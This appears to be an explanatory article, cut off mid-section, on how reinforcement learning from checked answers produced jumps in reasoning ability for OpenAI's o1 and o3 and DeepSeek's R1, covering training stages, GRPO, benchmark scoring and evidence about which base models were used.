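# Capability Jumps from Reinforcement Learning on Fixed Base Models, 2024–2025

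## Base models, reinforcement learning and why skipping pretraining matters

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The first and usually most expensive stage of building one, pretraining, produces a base model. Shorter stages then train the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. From about 2019 to 2024, most progress came from making the pretraining run bigger. In September 2024, the American company OpenAI released an early version of o1, which scored far higher in mathematics and programming than its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI credited the gain to reinforcement learning, one of the later stages. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o3 followed within months. Developers reportedly built these models on existing base models. If so, they no longer need a new pretraining run to make a large jump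 in ability.

### How a language model is made

Pretraining begins with a neural network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are random. The developer runs trillions of tokens of text through it and nudges the weights to make each actual next token more probable. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this procedure reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality or later use. That makes pretraining easy to scale, since nobody has to label the text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but only continues text, so it may well follow an exam question with more exam questions.

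Mid-training continues next-token prediction on more carefully selected data. The term has no settled definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes it as shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, with specialised material such as code, mathematics and instructions mixed into general text.

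Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, each a prompt with a good response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and is rewarded for the better ones. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward.

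Commercial developers rarely publish how much of each training stage they use, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a nearly complete account for a model with 32 billion weights, trained on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs).

| Stage | Training material | Amount and time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 5.5 trillion tokens, about 44.5 days |
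| Mid-training | Mathematics, code, question answering, instructions, thinking traces | Two runs of 100 billion tokens, about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Long documents plus mid-training data | 100 billion tokens, about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples with long written reasoning | About 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse responses | Several days, partly because the cluster was unstable |
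| Reinforcement learning | Problems, most with an automatic check | About 5 days, and later 21 more on 224 GPUs |

Olmo 3 is small compared with the leading commercial models, so its proportions may not apply to them. But the order of its training stages is typical.

### Learning from checked answers

The method behind the new models usually goes by the name that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, gave it: reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A checking program takes the place of the model of human preferences. In outline:

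1. Take a problem with a known answer, or with a test that any correct answer must pass.
2. Have the current model write several attempts, each with its own working.
3. Run the checker. It compares the final answer with the known one, or executes the code against the tests, and returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. Adjust the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable.
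5. Go on to the next problem with the updated model.

Wang and colleagues show that pretraining, fine-tuning and RLVR all fit one formula. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$, after the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. Each kind of training then moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} c_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

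where $|y|$ is the length of the text and $c_t$ sets how strongly, and in which direction, to push on each token. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning $c_t$ is always 1, and the text comes from outside the model. In the simplest form of learning from checked answers, $c_t$ is 1 for every token of a correct attempt and 0 for every token of a wrong one, and the text comes from the model itself. (Practical algorithms, such as the GRPO method behind DeepSeek-R1, also push failed attempts down.)

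Because the model generates its own training text, nobody has to write out solutions, but the model has to succeed sometimes. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem one time in four, at least one attempt will almost certainly succeed. If it solves the problem one time in a thousand, all 16 will fail about 98% of the time, leaving nothing to reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats RLVR as a search problem in which the reward is less noisy than human preference but positive signals can be rare. The search's success depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

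The loop also needs a checker that takes little compute and is nearly always right, since it may have to grade an enormous number of attempts. Mathematics problems with a single numerical answer and programming tasks with test suites can be checked this way, but essays and business plans can't. Even where a checker exists, it measures quality narrowly, since a program can pass every test and still be unreadable. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models can automate a domain when the base model knows enough about it and the domain offers exact feedback on correctness. In practice, reinforcement learning can be applied somewhat more widely. Ettinger and colleagues also used it on general chat, where no exact check exists, although the method still suits mathematics and code best.

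### Longer thinking and how to score it

RLVR mostly trains the chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. A model that writes out intermediate steps can use them in later ones, and it can detect a mistake and start again. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, reports that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computation spent on each answer after training. The second effect, called inference scaling, can come from a longer chain of thought or from more attempts.

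A score means little without the number of attempts allowed. The simplest measure, pass@1, is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model gets a problem right with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 10% chance per attempt becomes about 65% over ten. Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out the right attempt afterwards. Majority voting, or consensus, avoids that assumption by having the model answer many times and submit its most frequent answer.

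These measures can differ widely, even in OpenAI's own figures. With the same weights, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American school students, with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Voting raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because it helps only where the right answer is already the most common one. On a test of graduate science, voting changed o1's score by less than a point. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest thinking setting unless it stated otherwise, so even its pass@1 comparisons with GPT-4o reflect both training and longer thinking.

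### The tests

Six tests account for most of the evidence.

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has 15 questions, and the MAA (Mathematical Association of America), which runs it, allows three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes checking trivial. One question is worth almost seven percentage points.
- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing scores 25%. They are the hardest part of a set of 448 on which, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts, experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access 34%. The test has little room left: Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, lists a top score of 96.3%.
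- Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests and rates competitors on a scale like that of chess. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, rates models by simulating contests held after their training data ended. A rating of 808 falls at the 11th percentile of human competitors and 1,673 at the 89th.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model must change the code so that it passes tests it cannot see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company gave up reporting the score, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training.
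- ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids and asks for the rule that turns one into the other. Version 1 dates from 2019, and its tasks take people about 30 seconds each. Version 2, from March 2025, takes them about 300. Bases without any extra reasoning at test time still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes it unusually sensitive to what the later stages add.
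- FrontierMath is a set of original research-level problems, a typical one of which takes a specialist several hours. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the research group that maintains the test discloses that OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. The June 2026 revision dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from 2024 and 2025 rest on a flawed earlier version.

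### What skipping pretraining would change

In March 2025 the research organisation Forethought estimated that training a leading system takes about three months and that leading releases come one to two years apart. Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects them to stop growing at around nine months, which leading systems would reach in about 2027, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

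If a training run takes three months out of a cycle of a year or more, removing it does not shorten the cycle much, because research, data collection and engineering fill the rest. The run becomes the bottleneck only once the other work speeds up. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers such a scenario, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation improves the software behind the next. It tentatively concludes that retraining from scratch would slow this process without stopping it, and adds that post-training gains, which its modelling leaves out, might avoid the delay.

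Release schedules already give companies a reason to cut back on pretraining. The journalistic article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by Transformer, argues that OpenAI could not have had an efficient model with ten times the pretraining ready by summer 2025, so it released a better reasoning model with less pretraining than its predecessor. Discussions of these models often confuse less pretraining with none, and they tend to combine three claims that can each be true or false independently of the others.

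One claim is that the base was unchanged, meaning that the improved model started from the same pretrained weights as the model it is compared with. Published weights, or a training report that names the starting checkpoint, would be direct evidence. For closed models, there is usually only the company's own statement or hints such as an identical knowledge cut-off date. Mid-training makes the claim harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and thinking traces into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare it for the later stages, and a company that did the same to an old base could still say, loosely, that it had run no new pretraining. They also warn that most open RLVR research starts from bases whose training data only the developer has seen. If that data included test questions, reinforcement learning can appear to teach what the base had already memorised. They note that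 even rewards unrelated to correctness can then work as well as real ones.

Another claim is that the gain took little extra compute. A fixed base does not guarantee this, since a developer could use as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The claim should be judged by processor time, including failed runs and tuning. For Olmo 3, the main pretraining phase took roughly 40,700 GPU-days, and the 21-day extension of reinforcement learning took about 4,700, or 12% as much. That is a much smaller amount but not negligible, and it excludes the initial five-day run and all the earlier post-training. Compute at the time of use should also be counted, because a model that needs 1,000 attempts to reach its headline score shifts part of the computation from the developer to whoever runs it.

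The most important claim for the future is that each improved model could do the work that produces the next. RLVR resembles this in that the model learns from its own attempts, but people chose the problems, built the checkers and tuned the runs. Ettinger and colleagues had to try several settings at each stage because there is still little theory to guide post-training. The ARC Prize Foundation stresses the cost of gathering domain knowledge and building verifiers, which it expects industry investment to cover one field at a time. It also describes a loop that needs much less human labour, in which a model invents new tasks, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. The Foundation suggests this is how models may have come to do well on its own puzzles, through dense practice, so a rising score on the practised tasks would be weak evidence that the loop works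 more generally.

Better evidence would come from repeated rounds in which AI systems do the research themselves and the gains do not shrink, or from direct measurements of how well they do it. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) cites one such measurement, PostTrainBench, which tests how effectively AI systems can post-train other models.

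## OpenAI's o1 and o3: reported scores, dates and doubts about the base

OpenAI's models started the jump, but outsiders have had to infer much of how the company made them. OpenAI published scores, a few remarks about training and a technical paper on programming contests, none of which named the base model under o1 or o3. The company also used each name for at least two different models, and people often quote one model's score as if it belonged to another with the same name.

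### What OpenAI reported

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and published scores for the full o1, which it was still preparing for general use. The full model followed on 5 December, the date on its system card, a safety report (OpenAI, 2024). On 17 December OpenAI gave developers a newer o1, which *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) called "a new post-trained version" of the earlier one. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3 in a livestream but did not release it. In February 2025 the company planned to include o3's technology in GPT-5 instead of releasing o3 separately, according to *Making sense of OpenAI's models* (AI Futures Project). It changed that plan in April, and on 16 April it released a model called o3 together with a smaller one, o4-mini.

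The table below covers GPT-4o, o1 and the December version of o3. Most figures come from OpenAI's September announcement, its December post for developers and the livestream slides, which Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog* as they appeared. The ARC-AGI scores for o3 come from the test's makers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | o3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% in one attempt, 13.4% by a vote of 64 | September: 74.4% in one attempt, 83.3% by a vote of 64. 17 December version: 79.2% in one attempt | 96.7%, probably by vote |
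| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% in one attempt, 56.1% by a vote of 64 | September: 77.3% in one attempt, 78.0% by a vote of 64. 17 December version: 75.7% | 87.7%, probably by vote |
| Codeforces rating | 808, with 10 submissions per problem | 1,673 in September, with 10 submissions; 1,891 on the December slide | 2,727, with 10 submissions chosen from 1,162 samples |
| SWE-bench Verified | About 33% | 48.9% (17 December version) | 71.7% |
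| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 25% to 32%, depending on the thinking setting | 75.7% with 6 samples per task, 87.5% with 1,024 |
| FrontierMath | Under 2% (GPT-4) | About 2% in one attempt (o1-preview) | 25.2%, with heavy compute per answer |

OpenAI computed these scores in different ways. The December slides gave o1 83.3% on AIME and 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, exactly its September scores by majority vote among 64 answers. The bars for o1-preview also match its majority-vote scores. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article from a newsletter on language models, notes that the solid part of each bar in OpenAI's charts is the one-attempt score and the shaded top is the majority-vote score. The o3 figures were therefore probably majority-vote scores too.

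With majority voting, AIME scores rose from 13.4% for GPT-4o to 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3, and GPQA Diamond scores rose from 56.1% to 78.0% and then 87.7%. Most of the gain on both tests came with o1, though o3 could hardly have scored higher on AIME, since 96.7% is 29 of the 30 problems in that year's two papers. Differences of two or three points mean little here, because OpenAI reported 44.6% on AIME for o1-preview in September and 42.0% in December.

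For o3's Codeforces rating, the model wrote 1,162 candidate programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function ranked them to choose up to ten submissions. This procedure is described in the appendix of *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, although the paper presents o3 as a model that needs no contest strategy designed by people. OpenAI also lists how many of the 1,162 programs were correct, so readers can estimate how much the ranking helped. For eight of the problems that o3 solved, ten programs drawn at random would have had at most a one-in-five chance of including a correct one. The scoring rules slightly lowered the rating, because OpenAI assigned o3 the median human solving time and gave it no credit for working faster.

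OpenAI reported a larger gain on SWE-bench Verified from o1 to o3 than from the earlier releases. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 points and o1 added a similar amount, while o3 beat o1 by 22.8. Every model had up to five tries at producing a patch, and OpenAI used no special strategy for choosing among samples. Selection therefore can't explain o3's gain over o1, though longer thinking might explain some of it.

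### Two models named o3

The o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one it had shown in December 2024. The clearest evidence comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which tested both.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports the December model's results on 100 semi-private puzzles at two settings that OpenAI chose. With 6 samples per puzzle, the model scored 75.7% and used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it scored 87.5% and used about 57 million. Each sample averaged roughly 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 172 times as much compute raised the score by 12 points. At a later OpenAI price of $80 per million tokens, ARC Prize estimates that the two runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 per puzzle it had paid people.

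OpenAI had also trained the December model on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set, around 300 puzzles. In an exchange reproduced in *o3 oh my*, Rhythm Garg of OpenAI told critics that the puzzles made up a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company did no further tuning for the test. Using a public training set is legitimate, but ARC Prize never got to test a version trained without the puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped.

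After the April release, OpenAI confirmed to the Foundation that the public o3 was a different model from the December one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the changes OpenAI reported. The public model accepted images, while the December model handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the public model for chat and product use, had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, and did not allow it as much thinking as it had in December.

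| Test | December o3 | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% with 6 samples per task, 87.5% with 1,024 | 41% at low thinking, 53% at medium |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Test not yet launched; ARC Prize expected it might fall below 30% | 1.9% at low thinking, 2.9% at medium |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% (OpenAI's run) | About 10% (Epoch AI's run) |
| AIME | 96.7% on the 2024 papers, probably by vote | 98.4% on the 2025 papers, in one attempt with a Python interpreter |

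The drop on ARC-AGI-1 has at least three possible causes: fewer samples, no direct training on the puzzles, and a different model. The published scores can't distinguish between them. Results at the highest thinking setting don't help either, because the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize found that they were disproportionately the easy ones.

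Comparing the released o3 with o1 is more useful. The score rose from 25% to 41% at the low setting and from 31% to 53% at medium. The same setting name may not mean equal compute, and ARC Prize considers some indirect exposure to the public puzzles likely. Still, o3 gained 16 to 22 points without training directly on the test or drawing a thousand samples, though this is much less than the December gain.

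OpenAI (2025) reported in *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* that the released model set new records on Codeforces and SWE-bench. The SWE-bench result covers 477 of the 500 tasks because the rest would not run on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also warned against comparing the model's 98.4% on AIME with scores from models that had no access to a computer.

### The FrontierMath score

o3's FrontierMath score was the most surprising result of December and later the most distrusted. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped develop the test at Epoch AI, described o3's 25.2% as a one-attempt score, compared with about 2% for o1-preview in one attempt and 6% in eight. He had expected models to take about a year longer to reach 25%. "One attempt" means one submitted answer, regardless of how much computation produced it. According to a TechCrunch story republished by BusinessGhana as *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores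 lower*, OpenAI's research head, Mark Chen, had linked the figure to aggressive use of compute at test time.

According to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that the two runs used different versions of the test, one with 180 problems and one with 290, and Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. The 10% therefore does not refute the 25.2%, but it is the better guide to the performance customers got. It was several times the roughly 2% that GPT-4 and o1-preview scored, but about the same as the 11% that Epoch measured for o3-mini, a smaller and earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

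The other worry was OpenAI's funding of the test and its access to the problems. After Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported on the funding in January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch was still finalising this holdout set when it wrote, so the set can't have protected the December score. Many contributing mathematicians had not known of these arrangements, and Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement.

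OpenAI reported the 25.2% score itself and had access to the solutions to the problems. That access is not evidence that it trained on them, and no one has shown that it did. But according to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician could not vouch for the score without a test on the holdout set.

### Ten times the compute of o1

OpenAI's April post contains the only official figure for how much more training went into o3. The company wrote that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by "an additional order of magnitude" and that performance was still improving.

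The post doesn't define "training compute". Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the phrase almost certainly covers reinforcement learning alone. Its evidence is a graph from the April livestream that plots AIME scores for o1 and o3 against compute, with the final o3 at ten times the compute of the final o1. The earliest version of o1 on the graph has about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores around 25%. If the axis included pretraining, OpenAI would have had to get that score from a model with almost no pretraining, and to train many versions of o1 from base models whose pretraining had barely begun. That is hard to believe, but the paper's reading is still an inference because the presenters did not explain the axis.

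On this reading, training o3 did not take ten times as much compute as training o1. If reinforcement learning for o1 used, say, 5% as much compute as pretraining, the figure for o3 would be 50%, and the total would have risen by less than half. OpenAI has published neither percentage. Epoch thinks that the reinforcement learning behind o1, and probably o3, used less compute than the largest complete training runs of the time, though perhaps not by many orders of magnitude. It adds that, with failed experiments and trial runs included, development could have used far more compute than the final run.

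Training changed at the same time as the tenfold increase in thinking, so it is harder to tell how much training contributed. OpenAI says the released o3 outperforms o1 in ChatGPT at equal cost and latency, which suggests that longer thinking does not fully explain the improvement.

### Did it take three months?

Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote after the December livestream that progress from o1 to o3 had taken only three months, far faster than the one or two years between new pretrained models. His colleague Noam Brown also counted three months between the two announcements and expected the trajectory to continue. The announcements, on 12 September and 20 December, were 99 days apart.

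Whether 99 days measures progress depends on how long each model had already existed inside OpenAI. Write $L_{o1}$ and $L_{o3}$ for those delays before announcement. The time between the models themselves is then

$$T = 99 \text{ days} + L_{o1} - L_{o3}$$

The staff's count of the time between o1 and o3 is right if OpenAI waited equally long to announce each model. The researcher known as Davidad objected that the delays were not equal, because OpenAI had finished safety testing before it announced o1 but announced o3 as that testing began. *o3 oh my* accepts the point and estimates the real gap at four to five months.

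OpenAI's September post supports the objection. By the day of the announcement, OpenAI had measured the full o1, trained a copy of it further, and entered that copy in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. So o1 existed long enough before 12 September for OpenAI to do this work, but how much longer is unknown. The delay for o3 is also unknown, though the model must have existed for some time before OpenAI and ARC Prize could test it.

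The interval is different when measured by release dates. The public o3 came out 132 days after the full o1, a little over four months, which is the interval Epoch uses. It came out 216 days, or about seven months, after o1-preview. These intervals show how often customers got a better model, but the public o3 was a different o3 from the one Wei and Brown were talking about.

All of these intervals are shorter than one to two years, so Wei's comparison with pretraining holds even if "three months" understates the interval. The comparison is weaker as a forecast because, as *o3 oh my* notes, part of December's gain came from spending over $1,000 on a task, and OpenAI could not repeat that many times. The method was also new in 2024, when easy improvements were presumably still available.

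### Which base lay underneath

None of this settles whether OpenAI got its gains without new pretraining. OpenAI's system card for the released o3 describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought and a mixture of public, partner and user-provided data, but does not identify the base model in its account of the training. In the grades below, a shared base is "confirmed" only where OpenAI has said what the later model started from, and "likely" where several hints agree.

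| Pair of models | Same base? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| o1 and its olympiad version, o1-ioi | Confirmed | OpenAI resumed training from o1 |
| o1 of 5 December and o1 of 17 December | Confirmed | OpenAI called the later one a new post-trained version |
| o1-preview and o1 | Likely | OpenAI called o1-preview an early version of o1 and credited o1's lead to further training |
| GPT-4o and o1 | Likely | Outside reporting and knowledge cutoffs |
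| o1 and December o3 | Likely, less firmly | Staff remarks and an old data cutoff |
| o1 and released o3 | Unknown, probably different | Knowledge cutoffs and prices that point to GPT-4.1 |
| December o3 and released o3 | Unknown, probably different | OpenAI confirmed a different model but not a different base |

The olympiad version of o1 is a side branch, but it is the most fully documented case in the series. OpenAI continued reinforcement learning on o1 with an emphasis on hard programming problems, and measured the effect of each addition. The extra training raised the Codeforces rating from 1,673 to 1,807. Discarding programs that failed a problem's public tests raised it to 2,092, and a full procedure for grouping and ranking candidates raised it to 2,214. The starting weights were certainly fixed in this case. Training added 134 points and selection added 407, so most of the rise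 to 2,214 can't be credited to the additional reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't disclose how much extra training it did, and a longer run might well have changed the balance.

Patel and AJ (2025) make the plainest statement about the larger step, from GPT-4o to o1. Their report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, states as fact that OpenAI ran reinforcement learning on GPT-4o to get o1, but gives no source.

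The AI Futures Project reaches the same conclusion by inference, without the involvement of one member who formerly had inside knowledge. It relies mainly on the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has learned nothing about the world. Pretraining sets this date, and the group doubts that post-training can move it, so two models with different cutoffs are very unlikely to share a base. Matching cutoffs are much weaker evidence that two models do share a base, because a company could pretrain both on data that ends on the same day. Mid-training an old base on newer text would also move the cutoff, but the group would count the result as a new base.

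The group also compares prices, on the theory that larger models cost more per token. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-4o, a sixfold difference that would normally suggest o1 is a bigger model. But OpenAI had no real competitor for o1 at first and could have charged a premium, and long chains of thought also take more memory to serve. Price is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and the case for GPT-4o as the base rests mostly on the cutoffs and on SemiAnalysis.

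Even if that case is right, "GPT-4o" has to mean the pretrained weights behind the product. OpenAI kept updating the product, and Patel and AJ note that by mid-2025 it was no longer the same model as at launch. The GPT-4o scores in the first table come from a model that had already had ordinary post-training for chat, not from the raw base, so the comparison with o1 is between two kinds of post-training on what was probably the same base.

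OpenAI's Nat McAleese attributed the strength of December's o3 to "further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1", and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling* reports the same explanation for the model's lead. Wei's contrast with the slow pretraining cycle would also be odd if a new pretraining run had just finished. But none of them said that the base was the same, and a model can have both a new base and more reinforcement learning.

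The earliest test contest in the programming paper was on 23 December 2023, so o3's training data must have ended before then. That cutoff fits GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, better than a model pretrained in late 2024, though the base could still be a new model trained on old text.

Interconnects argued at the time that o3 used a larger base than o1, perhaps two to five times the size, with help from a model that OpenAI was developing under the codename Orion. On the livestream charts o3 used far more compute than o1, which a bigger model would explain. The token counts that ARC Prize published weaken this argument. The first price quoted for the six-sample run was $2,012 for about 33.5 million tokens, or $60 per million, the same rate as o1, so long answers and repeated sampling are enough to explain the bill. ARC Prize has since repriced the run twice using the rates of other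 OpenAI models, so the dollar figures are weak evidence of the model's size. The AI Futures Project also considered GPT-4.5, a much larger model, as the base, but judged it less likely because it would have required too much computation in too short a time.

The released o3's base is less clear. OpenAI may have continued to train the base behind o1 and then adapted the result for ChatGPT. The April post seems to support this, since it describes o3 as retracing pretraining's scaling path in reinforcement learning. The livestream graph also plots o1 and o3 on the same axes, with no sign that OpenAI started over for o3.

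The AI Futures Project thinks that OpenAI switched to GPT-4.1 as the base. In its account, December's o3 was a further-trained GPT-4o that cost too much to run as a product. Pretraining of the cheaper GPT-4.1 then went well, so OpenAI gave that base reasoning training and used the next available name. The smaller o4-mini would have come from GPT-4.1-mini in the same way. This explains why OpenAI dropped o3 and then revived it, why the public model was cheaper to run, and why the company told ARC Prize that it was a different model. ARC Prize's own wording is only "a different model", although The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation as a different architecture, which would nearly settle the question. The added image input doesn't help identify the base, since GPT-4o and o1 could already handle images.

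For the olympiad problems in the programming paper, which appeared in February 2025, OpenAI used a later version of o3 than the one it ran on Codeforces, with "additional fresher training data". The later version scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem, compared with 213 for o1-ioi. The newer data is consistent with a switch to a new base but doesn't prove it, because the data could instead have come from new problems for reinforcement learning.

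The GPT-4.1 account fits more of the evidence, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is right, a new pretraining run separates o1 from the released o3, and reinforcement learning does not account for the whole improvement. The tenfold compute figure would then compare training on two different bases. The December version of o3 is better evidence of a large gain on an old base, since it scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI never released that model, so outsiders cannot rerun it with one sample per problem to see how much of the gain remains.

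## DeepSeek-R1: a documented training run on a known base

Outsiders have had to guess the base model for o1 and o3 from knowledge cutoffs and prices. DeepSeek, by contrast, released the weights of two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, on 20 January 2025 and stated that both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, whose weights it had published a few weeks earlier. It described the training in a paper that month. In September, *Nature* published a fuller version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), which adds the batch sizes, data counts and costs missing from the first.

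DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine the models for the journal, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls rare for an AI company. Anyone can run the released models on their own tests. The pretraining data remains private, so outsiders have only DeepSeek's account of what the base model was trained on before reinforcement learning.

V3-Base has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so it takes little compute to run for its size. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, then gave it ordinary post-training to produce V3, a chat model. V3, R1-Zero and R1 all started from the same pretrained weights, so any difference between their scores comes from later training or from the length of their answers.

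### How GRPO scores a group of answers

DeepSeek trained both reasoning models with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which it had introduced in earlier work on mathematics. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training.) The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and a checker gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that answer did than the rest of its group:

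$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation. The advantage $A_i$ serves as $c_t$ in the general training formula given earlier, so training pushes the probability of every token in answer $i$ up or down in proportion to $A_i$.

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. Suppose 4 answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0.

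1. The mean reward is $4/16 = 0.25$.
2. Each correct answer lies 0.75 above the mean and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The variance is $(4 \times 0.75^2 + 12 \times 0.25^2)/16 = 0.1875$, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.433.
3. Each correct answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

The 16 advantages add up to zero, so the method makes some answers more likely and others less likely. The size of the change depends on how rare successful answers were.

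| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none wrong |

A single success among 16 gets a strong push, which helps the model learn from hard problems. When all the answers succeed or all fail, the question teaches nothing. (DeepSeek also rewarded answers for setting out their working in the required format. If all 16 do so, the extra reward raises every $r_i$ equally and cancels out.)

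GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the updated weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in the favoured direction. The last term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could change a great deal over the whole run even though each step was small.

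The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. This is hard to predict when a long answer may reverse its own conclusion halfway through. GRPO instead uses the group average as its baseline. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning. GRPO has been widely influential. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun calls R1 "quite influential" among researchers, and DeepSeek still used GRPO, for thousands of steps, in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

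### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

R1-Zero is the simpler of the two models. DeepSeek applied GRPO to V3-Base without first showing it any worked examples. It used reasoning problems whose solutions a program could check: about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in contest programming, 8,000 bug fixes, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

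Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million answers. To save time, DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 answers at once, then split them into 16 batches and updated the weights after each batch.

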